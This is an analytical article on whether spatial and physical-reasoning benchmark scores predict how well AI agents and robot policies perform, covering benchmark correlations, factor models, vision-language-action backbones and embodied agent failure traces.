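Tests that have little to do with each other can still correlate highly because both track general capability. Epoch AI's benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with the ECI. If two tests each correlated with general capability at 0.9 and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is more than the 0.68 Epoch AI found for benchmarks from different categories. The 0.90 is somewhat inflated because the index includes the benchmarks it is compared with, but even 0.85 would give 0.72. A correlation of 0.7 between a ball test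 and an agent test is therefore no evidence that agents need the physical reasoning that the ball test measures.

A similar problem affects correlations among the physical tests. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) compared 12 physical benchmarks with nine general ones. A model's document-reading score predicted its position on the main axis of the physical tests about as well as the physical tests predicted one another. A document-reading test could therefore be nearly as useful as a physical test for ranking models in "physical AI".

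### How the choice of models changes the answer

Newer models are better at almost everything, so comparisons that include older models show high correlations between almost any two tests. Epoch AI warns about this for METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Those results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart would rank in the same order even on an unrelated test, such as spelling. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), estimated capability and release date have a rank correlation of 0.88 across 757 models.

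To remove this trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and analyzed how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which by the formula above means the average correlation fell from about 0.88 to 0.71. Zhu used a similar method on 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. The general factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error includes no fall at all. Kearns instead removed the effect of model size, using 19 language tasks, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So neither a model's release date nor its size fully explains its general level.

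A model's average score on other tests also helps predict its score on a test it hasn't taken. Zhu took four tests of paid work and tool use, hid the scores on one at a time, and tried to predict them. Release date and size accounted for 46% of the differences between models, while a simple average of the other 11 tests accounted for 77%. Using three factors instead of one average raised this only to 81%, and some prediction methods showed no gain. *PACE* (2026) offers a reason to expect such success. Repairing software requires planning, writing code and checking it, and cheaper question-and-answer tests already measure all three. None of Zhu's 12 tests involves images, so the study can't show whether a physical test would improve the forecast.

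Comparing only similar models has the opposite effect from pooling old and new ones. Medical schools have known this problem for decades. They admit applicants with high test scores and later find that, among their students, the scores barely predict who will do well. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, explain that this underestimates the test, because the rejected applicants, who would probably have done worse, are missing from the data. Statisticians call it range restriction. If the original correlation is r and the remaining group has only a fraction u of the original spread in test scores, the new correlation is

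r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

A correlation of 0.8 across all models would shrink to 0.41 among models with a third of the spread, even though the relationship between the test and the work hadn't changed. A test that has become too easy makes this worse. *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests* describes the same effect in medical admissions, where the best applicants all reach the maximum grade, so the grade no longer distinguishes between them. VPCT will have this weakness too once most new models solve nearly all of its 100 drawings.

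Selection can even reverse a correlation. If a school accepts students with either excellent grades or an excellent interview, its students with weaker grades will tend to have interviewed well. Grades and interview performance will then be negatively correlated among the students, even if they are unrelated among the applicants. Something like this may have happened in *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026), which compared scores on a math benchmark with scores on MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles told as stories. The correlation was about +0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a subset of 188 in which well-known models were overrepresented. Model size explains only part of the difference, since the correlation was still −0.68 among the subset's models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

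Which of these correlations is the right one depends on the question. Someone who wants to know roughly when models will be able to run a small shop can use the wide comparison. A shop owner choosing between two models released this autumn needs the narrow one, where a difference of a few points on a physics test probably means little. It is harder to tell whether poor physical reasoning itself holds an agent back, because that requires comparing models of the same general ability that differ in physical reasoning.

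### What remains after removing general level

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attempts something similar with the data behind the ECI. The first principal component explained about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging among the main benchmarks from 0.30 for graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest math problems, so it seems to reflect general capability.

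The second component had large weights of both signs. TheAgentCompany (0.42), which simulates office work, and OSWorld (0.35), in which a model operates a computer, had positive weights. The negative weights included VideoMME (−0.35), a set of questions about videos, and VPCT (−0.28). Taken at face value, this means that models that were better at predicting where balls go than their general level would suggest were a little worse than expected at office work. If poor physical reasoning limited computer agents, we would expect VPCT's weight to have the same sign as those of the agent tests.

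This is weak evidence. The second component was barely larger than one would expect from random numbers, and some opposition between tests is unavoidable. Because the components are at right angles to each other, if the weights in the first are all positive, the second must have both positive and negative weights. Only the pattern of which tests end up together is informative. When the first component weights five tests equally, removing it forces the average correlation between them to about −1/4, whatever the models are like. So the average of −0.24 that Krakauer found after removing the first component from five tests does little to support his reading that models trade one skill for another.

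The companies' different priorities are a simpler explanation for that pattern. In Epoch AI's data, the five models with the highest values on the second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the article calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and apparently not on video or advanced math. That difference in priorities doesn't show whether an agent needs physical reasoning. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have made models from the same company look more alike than they are.

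Some benchmarks on the agent side also involve spatial skill. OSWorld requires a model to find its way around a screen. Another, with a weight of 0.33, is based on Factorio, a game about building factories in which machines and conveyor belts have to fit together. The result is therefore slight evidence against the idea that a low VPCT score by itself predicts poor computer work, but it doesn't show that spatial skill in general is irrelevant to agents.

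### One deep ability or many trained ones

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce a large general factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and must be improved individually. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers can afford to work on all of them at once.

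In AI, skill at one task has sometimes carried over to other tasks and sometimes not. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text outperformed specialized programs on many language tasks.

Forecasts from physical failures are less durable if the link between physical reasoning and other skills is contingent. If developers trained their models on millions of ramp puzzles, VPCT scores could stop predicting how well models do bookkeeping, even if the scores had predicted it well for years.

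Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries, though it notes that this training might carry over to other tasks. Krakauer also reports a possible sign of specialization. The first component explained 92% of the variance on his five tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released in the following six months. Each figure is based on just seven models, so a couple of unusual ones could account for the drop.

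A good test would be to write a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for, and see whether its scores still follow models' general ability. Epoch AI points out that outsiders can't do this with confidence, because they don't know what the training data contains. It also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention than others, which resembles Narayanan's objection to Moravec's paradox. If researchers mostly hear about the tests on which physical skill lags behind, they will overestimate how independent it is of general ability.

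### Four abilities instead of one

A September 2026 extension of the ECI scores each model on four abilities. Its developers wanted to put people on the same scale as AI models, which is impossible with one number because most people solve nearly every VPCT drawing but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

The developers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most. VPCT helps define "Fluid Intelligence", along with the abstract colored-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2. The Remote Labor Index, in which agents carry out real freelance projects, helps define "Agentic Capabilities". The remaining two abilities cover scientific knowledge and older question-and-answer tests. None of the four is specifically physical, so the model groups predicting a ball's path with solving abstract puzzles rather than as a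 separate skill.

The model puts VPCT and the Remote Labor Index on different axes, but this is only weak evidence that predicting a ball's path and doing freelance work draw on different abilities. The model was fitted to a table with a row for every test-taker and a column for every benchmark, and only 6% of the cells contain a score, about six per test-taker. Many different sets of abilities explain so few scores equally well. When the developers fitted the model without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes.

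They therefore added priors, which are assumptions that guide a statistical model where the data don't settle the answer. One prior required human experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. Another made it likely that each new model in a family improves on the last. With both priors, all ten runs found the same axes, but they still placed people differently. Six runs put the best AI models above the average person in fluid intelligence, and four put them below.

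The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. Some of that improvement must come from the human scores, since a single index can't fit them. The human scores may also be one reason VPCT shares an axis with the grid puzzles. People do well on both, which would push the tests toward the same axis even if they were only loosely related among AI models. Benchmarks on different axes can still be correlated. If each new generation of models improves in both fluid intelligence and agentic work, a VPCT score will predict success at freelancing.

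### Adding skills or multiplying them

Any model that includes several abilities has to specify how they combine. A strong ability can sometimes make up for a weak one, as when a person who is bad at mental arithmetic relies on a good memory for prices, but knowledge of anatomy can't make up for a surgeon's shaky hands. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for each case. Both formulas use the S-curve S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability.

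In the compensatory form, the skills θ₁ and θ₂ are added before they go through the curve. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) also gives each skill a weight w, so that with a task difficulty of d,

P(success) = S(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ − d).

In the non-compensatory form, each skill has its own difficulty b and its own curve, and the results are multiplied:

P(success) = S(θ₁ − b₁) × S(θ₂ − b₂).

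Suppose a model has a spatial skill of −2 and a planning skill of +3, both weights are 1, and all difficulties are 0. The sum is 1, and S(1) is about 0.73, so the model will probably succeed. In the product form, its chances are 0.12 for the spatial part and 0.95 for the planning part, which multiply to about 0.11. The table shows what happens when a developer improves one skill by two points.

| Spatial skill | Planning skill | Chance of success, sum | Chance of success, product |
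|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| −2 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

If an agent's performance is the sum of its planning and spatial skills, improving either one helps equally. But if performance is the product of the two, weak spatial skill is a bottleneck, and better planning barely helps until spatial skill improves.

The four-ability model worked well only as a sum. The product version didn't converge, meaning the fitting procedure never settled on an answer. A mixture of the two converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions than the sum.

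AI models may still have bottlenecks. A procedure that doesn't settle doesn't refute the product form, and with 94% of the cells empty, the failure may only reflect a lack of data. Benchmark scores also average over many tasks, which can hide a bottleneck. Suppose a fifth of the tasks in a benchmark require spatial skill. A model that fails all of those and solves 95% of the rest scores 76%, the same as a model that solves 76% of each kind. The equal scores make it look as if the first model's other strengths make up for its weakness, even though it completes none of the spatial tasks.

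Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at 1,040 planning problems, each with a right-or-wrong result. They compared formulas with one to four skills on results from small and medium-sized open models. A formula that adds two skills was hardly better than a one-skill formula at predicting held-out answers, and both were correct 84.7% of the time. Multiplying the two skills raised accuracy to 86.1% and gave the best balance between accuracy and simplicity. This small improvement came from changing how the skills combine, not from adding a skill.

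Planning problems can test two skills. The first is working out which actions are possible now and what each will change. The second is recognizing whether a goal can be reached at all, and what has to happen in every plan that reaches it. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first skill but did little for the second. A model can therefore improve at single steps and still fail almost as often on problems that need both skills.

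## Does better spatial understanding make a better robot?

If poor spatial understanding limits any machine, it should limit robots. Robots also allow a more direct test than comparing benchmark scores, because many robot policies start out as vision-language models. Researchers can measure a model's spatial understanding, turn the model into a robot policy, and see whether models with better spatial understanding make better robots.

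### From answering questions to moving an arm

A vision-language model contains a vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers, and a language model, which takes those numbers and some text and writes an answer. Engineers turn it into a robot policy by training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, usually under a person's control. The model learns to take a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and output the movement that came next in the recording. The original model is called the policy's backbone.

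Some policies treat movement as a kind of text. OpenVLA divides movements into small steps and gives each a symbol, which the model writes as it would a word. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a separate network to output smooth movements. According to the *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), this network has 300 million parameters and is attached to a backbone of about 3 billion. OpenVLA has a backbone of 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 recordings.

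That is a lot of robot time but very little compared with the pictures and captions on the web, which is why designers start from a vision-language model. A model that can already recognize a ladle and interpret "behind the kettle" should only have to learn how to move. *GEAR-VLA* (2026) extends this idea by training the backbone first on spatial questions, pointing and tracing paths, and only then on continuous robot movements, in the expectation that the spatial skills will carry over.

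### Nine backbones and one recipe

Existing robots are a poor test of this expectation because their makers used different recordings and added different parts. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore converted nine vision-language models using the same method. Some of the team work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models in the comparison.

The recipe adds one slot to the model's input, after the image and the instruction. A small network turns what the model computes at that slot into the next few movements of the gripper, including whether to open or close. The new parts make up less than 1% of the parameters. The policy gets one small camera image and no information about the position of its own arm, so it has to rely on the image.

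Zhang and colleagues tested the policies in three simulators. In Calvin, a policy trains at three tables and then must carry out five instructions in a row at a fourth table with different colors. SimplerEnv uses four short tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, to test policies trained on recordings of a real robot. Libero-Long has ten longer tasks with a variety of objects. The table shows five of the nine backbones.

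| Backbone | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (tasks completed, out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | Libero-Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |

The team also gave each backbone a general score. For the Qwen models, this was the average of 18 question-answering tests, a few of which tested spatial understanding. The score's correlation with success was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero-Long. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv.

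With only nine models, the two negative correlations are compatible with no relationship, or even a moderate positive one. Kosmos-2's win on SimplerEnv depends on a single task, stacking one cube on another. Kosmos-2 succeeded in 29% of attempts, while seven of the other eight models never succeeded. On the remaining three tasks it averaged 71%, behind Qwen3VL-8B at 78% but ahead of Qwen3VL-30B at 60%.

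The high correlation on Calvin is shaky too. All six Qwen models beat the other three on Calvin, but the smallest of the Qwen3 models did best. The correlation therefore comes mainly from the difference between Qwen and the rest, where the general score is least reliable. PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 aren't built for general questions, so the team scored them on a few tests that suited them and then lowered their scores.

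A robot still needs a good backbone. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5VL-7B from random starting values, its Calvin score fell from 4.06 to 1.77 and its SimplerEnv success from 47% to 18%. Perhaps all nine models interpret images well enough to be useful, and the remaining differences between them matter less, which would be a case of range restriction. Tests on real robots in *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) also showed no simple ranking. Larger backbones weren't consistently better, and although Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, only the robot using PaliGemma-2 ever folded a shirt.

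### More spatial training, same robot

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether teaching a model more about space improves its control of a robot, since a correlation can't establish this. Before converting Qwen2.5VL-3B, they trained it on many questions about sizes, positions and distances, such as how many square metres a room has. Its score on VSI-Bench, the test with scans of real rooms, rose by about 15%, but the converted model scored 3.85 on Calvin, compared with 3.86 without the extra training.

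Other kinds of training had similar results. Training on pointing to places in an image improved pointing by about 20%, but the Calvin score fell to 3.78. Training on questions about robot recordings, such as which arrow shows where the arm will move next, improved the score on that kind of question by 60%, but the Calvin score fell to 3.76. All seven variants the team tried, across two model sizes, scored slightly below the original on Calvin.

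Calvin was the only simulator where models that scored higher on the questions also controlled robots better. If spatial knowledge had been the reason, extra spatial training should have helped, but it didn't. The correlation more likely reflects some broader difference between the model families. Alternatively, the extra training may have improved spatial understanding but damaged something else. The variant that also trained on general questions lost less performance than the other two of its size, which fits this explanation.

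*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) followed up with seven kinds of questions and found that strengthening such skills does not reliably produce a better policy. Training on robot recordings beforehand helped consistently. But the best version was trained first to locate objects and understand first-person views, then on the recordings, so well-chosen spatial training may still be useful preparation.

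### Seeing well enough to grasp

A model needs only rough positions to tell whether a spoon is to the left of a cup, but a robot picking up the spoon has to know where the handle is to within about a centimetre and which way it points. A vision encoder trained on web images and captions may not capture these details.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the encoder matters by freezing it, or leaving its parameters unchanged, during robot training. Qwen2.5VL-7B's Calvin score fell from 4.06 to 2.82, and PaliGemma-1's fell from 3.51 to 0.50. Freezing the numbers that represent words made little difference. With its encoder frozen, the 7B model still had about twice as many trainable parameters as the whole 3B model but did much worse, so the drop wasn't only due to having fewer parameters to train.

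The encoder seems to need information about movement that training on question answering doesn't provide. To test whether the problem was too little exposure to simulated images, the team gave Qwen3VL-4B an extra round of training in which it predicted robot movements from real photographs. They then froze the encoder and converted the model into a policy as usual. The policy succeeded in 27.6% of SimplerEnv attempts without the extra round, 28.0% when the encoder was also frozen during that round, and 45.7% when the encoder was trained during it. Exposure to simulated images can't explain the gain, because all the photographs were real.

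The extra round used the same recordings as the robot training that followed, so in effect the encoder got its robot training early. When the encoder was also trained during the conversion, the extra round raised success only from 56.3% to 59.4%, or three more successes in 96 attempts. So the experiment is better evidence about what the encoder lacks than about how to build a better robot.

### Answering, pointing and acting in the same scenes

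Calvin and SimplerEnv were not designed to test spatial reasoning, and estimating a room's size has little to do with handling a carrot. In October, *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison. In its simulated homes, a model answers questions about a scene, points to the object that an instruction refers to, and then serves as the backbone of a robot that must carry out the instruction. The instructions require choosing between similar objects, for example "Reach the tool on the second leftmost of the countertop."

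The robot policy follows the design of π0.5, the successor to π0, with Qwen3.5-4B as its backbone. In the basic version the backbone is frozen, so the robot uses exactly the model that was tested. The main measure, soft success, counts both completed tasks and attempts in which the robot clearly headed for the right target but didn't finish.

On new layouts, the basic policy had 41.6% soft success and completed 27.9% of the tasks. The team then used layouts from the training recordings but asked for a different object. Soft success fell to 16.1%, and the robot targeted the wrong object in 70% of attempts. In one case, when told to reach the largest food item, an oatmeal box, it reached for the bag of chips that had been the target in training. A robot that does well in a familiar kitchen may be repeating what it did in training instead of following the instruction. *Robust Skills, Brittle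 Grounding* (2026) also describes this problem in tests that keep objects in fixed places.

Chen and colleagues tested whether spatial scores predict behavior in five versions of the robot's policy. For each version, they ranked 14 tasks by how well Qwen3.5-4B answered questions about them, by how well it pointed, and by how often the robot succeeded. The rank correlations with success were 0.56 to 0.71 for question answering and 0.58 to 0.75 for pointing. Pointing was the better predictor for two of the best versions and question answering was better for the basic version, but with 14 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance.

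These correlations compare tasks rather than models, so they could come from anything that makes a task harder in general. One such factor may be the number of objects to choose from. The basic policy averaged 57% soft success in the four tasks with two candidate objects, not far above a coin toss, and 35% in the five tasks with four or more. Pointing to the right object by luck also gets harder with more objects, so pointing accuracy and soft success could fall together even if the robot made no use of its backbone's spatial knowledge.

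Across ten navigation tasks, such as going to the fridge or a corner booth, the published figures show a rank correlation of about zero between accuracy on direction questions and success in reaching the destination. But the model got only 30% of those questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its scores could not predict much. The robot also seems to have relied on familiar routes. In a related test in one of the houses, it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts when it started in the area where it had trained, and in none of 20 when it started from new places in the kitchen.

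### Marking the right target

Chen and colleagues then trained a version of the policy that gets an extra camera image with a red dot on the correct target. The simulator supplies the dot, so the robot no longer has to work out which object "second leftmost" refers to. Soft success rose from 41.6% to 60.3% on new layouts, and from 16.1% to 38.0% with changed instructions in familiar layouts. Training the backbone further, or starting from a policy trained on a large set of other robot recordings, changed either figure by less than two points.

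The improvement with the dot is stronger evidence about the cause of the failures than the correlations are. The dot gave the policy the target's location, and the policy did better on the same tasks with the same backbone and recordings. A task being hard for everyone can't explain that difference. Identifying the target must therefore be a bottleneck in these tasks, though some of the gain may have come from the dot guiding the arm as it approached rather than from choosing the right object.

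Even with the dot, the robot went for a wrong target in 44% of attempts with changed instructions. Part of the problem is the training recordings. In one task, they always showed the requested book on the same side. After the team added recordings of the robot approaching from a point midway between the two books, wrong choices fell from 80% to 44%, but the share of completed tasks stayed at 10%.

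A real robot has no simulator to draw the dot. When Qwen3.5-4B placed it instead, soft success on new layouts was 48.8%, achieving over a third of the gain from perfect dots. Qwen3.5-4B was already the robot's backbone, so it evidently contained useful information about the target that the basic policy wasn't using. Having it point made that information available to the arm. Two models that were better at pointing, Qwen3.5-9B and Molmo2-8B, gave slightly lower success (47.3% and 47.1%), so small differences in pointing accuracy did not predict which model would help the robot most.

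### The backbone that scored 0.9%

Chen and colleagues also took the backbone out of the finished π0.5 policy and tested it on the spatial questions, where it got 0.9% right. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25%. A score so far below chance mainly shows that the model no longer gave valid answers, since invalid answers count as wrong.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports a similar collapse. After Qwen3-VL was trained only on robot recordings, its score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%, again far below chance. A policy that can't answer questions may still be able to reach for things.

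Some knowledge does appear to be lost, though. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA with its original backbone and found large drops in nearly every kind of knowledge, including arrows and traffic signs. Color was the exception, perhaps because robots need it to find things. *MAPS* (2025) describes earlier work in which robot training also degraded the depth information in OpenVLA's vision encoder, leaving only coarse, nearly uniform depth maps. This spatial loss doesn't depend on the model's ability to write an answer.

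*Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes restoring the lost abilities by merging the robot policy's parameters with another model's, without further training. Even if this improved the robot, it wouldn't show that the policy had kept the knowledge, because the other model could have supplied it. Testing the original backbone doesn't test the finished policy unless the backbone stays frozen.

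### Knowing which object and picking it up

Different robot tests lead to opposite conclusions about where policies fail. In *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2025), policies usually moved toward the right object but failed to handle it. The team's fine-tuned version of π0 got its gripper close to the right object in 84.5% of attempts but completed the task in only 30.4%. The tasks, which extend SimplerEnv, mostly name or describe the object, as in "put the carrot on the plate".

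GEOMIND, published in November, makes choosing the object much harder. Many of its tasks use identical cubes, so the robot has to identify the right one by its position, as when it is told to move to "the second cube from the left". In others the cubes move first, and the robot has to find the one that started in the middle. The best of six learned policies succeeded in 26.4% of attempts. A simple scripted controller that received the target's coordinates from the simulator succeeded in 99.3%, so the movements themselves are easy.

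As with the red dot, identifying the target for the policy helped a lot. When Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *GEOMIND*, named the target and marked it in the image, π0.5's success rate rose from 11.3% to 39.2%. The policy still failed most of the time, but the team hadn't trained it for these tasks or this setup, and had disabled its control of the gripper and of rotation. The remaining failures therefore don't show how well it could do with proper preparation.

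The two sets of results are compatible because the instructions place different demands on the robot. The original SimplerEnv scenes contain only the object to move and the place to put it, so a robot hardly needs spatial reasoning to choose between them. It isn't surprising that Zhang and colleagues could predict so little about success there from a backbone's question scores. When Fang and colleagues added distracting objects and replaced names with hints such as "rabbit's favorite vegetables", the fine-tuned π0 approached the right object in only 38.9% of attempts. Better understanding should help much more when the hard part is finding the target than when it is gripping it.

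### Comparing models and comparing tasks

Chen and colleagues also tested agents that control the robot by writing code. A language model writes a Python program for each task and revises it over ten practice attempts, using feedback from the simulator. The final program then runs unchanged in the new layouts. The program can move the arm and the base, and call two other models, one to point at objects and one to answer questions about the camera images.

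| Model writing the code | Spatial questions correct (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 77.8 | 33.3 |
| Fable 5.1 | 70.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.8 | 5.1 |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.7, although a random ordering of five models would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in nine. The three large commercial models are far ahead of the small Qwen models on both measures, but among those three, Fable 5.1 had the lowest spatial score and completed the most tasks. Every program used the same two models to interpret its camera images, so the spatial skill of the model that wrote the program mattered less than it would in a robot policy. The ability to write a program that detects a failed movement and tries again may have mattered more. The Qwen programs rarely targeted a wrong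 object, but only because more than 80% of their attempts ended without the robot targeting any object.

Spatial scores thus roughly predict robot performance when models differ greatly in general ability, but they are a poor guide for choosing between backbones of similar quality. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that instruct a robot policy in words. Three versions of Gemini 2.5 did about equally well despite different benchmark scores, and letting a model reason before answering made more difference than its size.

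Scores on question-answering and pointing tests can help predict which tasks a given robot will fail, if the task involves choosing a target and the scores are well above chance. Someone buying a warehouse robot would learn more than these scores show by leaving the shelves as they are, asking for a different box, and seeing which one the robot goes to.

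## Which physical errors stop a model from finishing a task

A robot that picks up the wrong box can put it back and take the right one, but it can't undo dropping an egg. Whether a physical error stops a task depends on what the agent does next, which a single question about a picture can't show. Three benchmarks from October 2026 let models act over many steps and record where their attempts fail.

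### Ten models, 1,000 cases

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on the Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of 1,000 cases in five domains, most of them from 32 existing tests. Three domains (geometry, spatial reasoning and affordance) consist of questions about pictures or videos, such as how far the camera moved, which way a dog is facing or where to hold a pair of scissors. In the other two, planning and manipulation, the model has to act. Most planning tasks offer ready-made actions, such as picking up a bar of soap, while in manipulation tasks the model directs a simulated robot. A separate program checks whether the goal has been reached, so a model can't pass just by saying it has finished.

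The table shows the percentage of cases each model got right. "Open" means that anyone can download the version tested.

| Model | Access | Spatial questions | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 71.6 | 70.1 | 44.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 69.4 | 80.3 | 41.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Closed | 68.9 | 36.9 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 67.5 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 65.4 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
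| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 62.0 | 63.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 60.7 | 44.6 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | 51.6 | 31.2 | 20.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Open | 50.6 | 19.1 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Open | 48.0 | 19.1 | 11.0 |

Qwen 3.8 Max nearly matches GPT-6 Astra on the spatial questions but completes fewer than half as many planning tasks (58 to 126). About half of that gap, 35 tasks, comes from ScienceWorld, a text-only simulation of school science experiments. Another 24 come from household chores in simulated rooms, where seeing could matter.

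### Do spatial scores predict planning?

The table has enough numbers to calculate a correlation. If x is a model's spatial score and y its planning score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ).

Across all ten models, the averages are 61.57 and 46.18. GPT-6 Astra is 7.83 points above the first and 34.12 above the second, so it adds 267 to the sum on top. Qwen 3.8 Max is 7.33 above the first but 9.28 below the second, so it subtracts 68. The full calculation is

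r = 1,283.5 / √(670.3 × 3,832.8) ≈ 0.80.

For the seven closed models alone, the averages are 66.50 and 56.06, and

r = 128.8 / √(96.3 × 1,458.9) ≈ 0.34.

Much of the higher correlation comes from the three open models, which are weak at both. Some drop is expected without them, because the closed models' spatial scores are less than half as spread out, and that narrower range alone would lower the correlation from 0.80 to about 0.53. The rest of the drop could be due to Qwen 3.8 Max, since the correlation among the closed models is 0.60 without it.

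Samples this small allow only rough conclusions. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.34 to 0.95 for the ten models and −0.55 to 0.87 for the seven. Models with better spatial scores probably also plan better across a wide range of ability, but among the best models the link could be strong, absent or negative.

Spatial skill is also an odd predictor of the planning score, because 94 of the 157 planning tasks use only text or symbols. Without those tasks, the correlation falls to 0.71 for all ten models and rises to 0.57 for the closed ones. The rise would make sense if spatial skill helped mainly on visual tasks, but it is well within the margin of error.

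### What the models got wrong

Huang and colleagues also recorded what the models did and how the simulated world changed in response. Unlike the correlations, these traces show why a model failed a task.

In one household task, the model had to clean a bar of soap and put it in the basin of a bath. DeepSeek cleaned the soap but put it in "Bathtub", the simulator's name for the outer fixture, when the goal required "BathtubBasin". It finished with one of three goal conditions met. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, but then moved the soap to the basin and met all three. The simulator's labels partly explain the mistake, since most people would call both places "the bath". The mistake was also easy to undo, because the soap was still within reach.

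Losing hold of an object delays a model more. In one of Calvin's five-instruction sequences, DeepSeek lifted a block but lost it while carrying it, and the block ended up back at a height of about 2 cm. DeepSeek spent rounds 17 to 27 trying to retrieve it and started stacking in round 28. Opus 5.5 went from retrieving the block to stacking it in two rounds. Both completed the sequence, Opus in 18 rounds and DeepSeek in 37. They were allowed 40 rounds, but most of the other models were allowed only 20, which would not have been enough for DeepSeek to recover.

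A model can also check the wrong thing. When DeepSeek had to place a ball in a bin, it moved the gripper to within 2.8 mm of the target position, but four later checks showed that the gripper wasn't holding the ball.

The sitting tasks show most clearly how a model can wrongly treat an action as having worked. In eight of the planning tasks, the model has to steer a simulated body to a seat and sit down. All ten models failed all eight tasks. In at least 22 of the 80 failed attempts, the model got within 20 cm of the seat and gave the command to sit. On one couch task, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek gave the command, reported that they were seated and stopped, Gemini 4 Argon after 44 of the 101 allowed rounds and DeepSeek after 70.

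When every model fails every time, the test may be at fault. The program that checks for sitting doesn't report which condition of posture or contact was missing, so the models may have come close. Still, both models stopped early because of a false assumption. The models can clearly use sitting as a step in a plan, since the same ten models completed 27 of 30 sitting tasks in VirtualHome, where sitting is a single symbolic command.

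Two other errors come from questions about pictures, so there is no record of either one ruining a task. One is misjudging distances by a constant factor. Gemini 4 Argon and Qwen 3.5 397B were both off by about 30% on average when estimating distances in computer-generated scenes. Gemini's estimates were typically too short by a similar factor throughout a picture, so multiplying them all by the best single number for that picture reduced its error to 6.5%. Qwen's error was still 20% after the same correction. An agent with Gemini's error could correct most of it using one known length, such as the width of its own gripper. When a question gave a reference for scale, Gemini's height estimates were off by less than 1%.

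The other error is confusing someone else's left and right. All ten models scored at least 80% when asked which of two objects was further left in a picture. But when asked what was on the left or right of a person or animal in the scene, Qwen 3.5 27B got six of seven questions wrong in all five runs. It was probably answering from the camera's point of view, since guessing would have produced a more even mix of right and wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon got all seven right in every run. A robot with Qwen's error might put a patient's water glass on the side where their arm is in plaster, and not notice the mistake when it checked.

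### Broken programs

Some failures that look physical are ordinary coding errors. Qwen 3.8 Max made errors in 103 of its 200 rounds on Calvin, and 95 of them were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which stop the program from running, so the arm can't carry it out. Qwen's score of zero on Calvin is therefore poor evidence about how well it understands objects.

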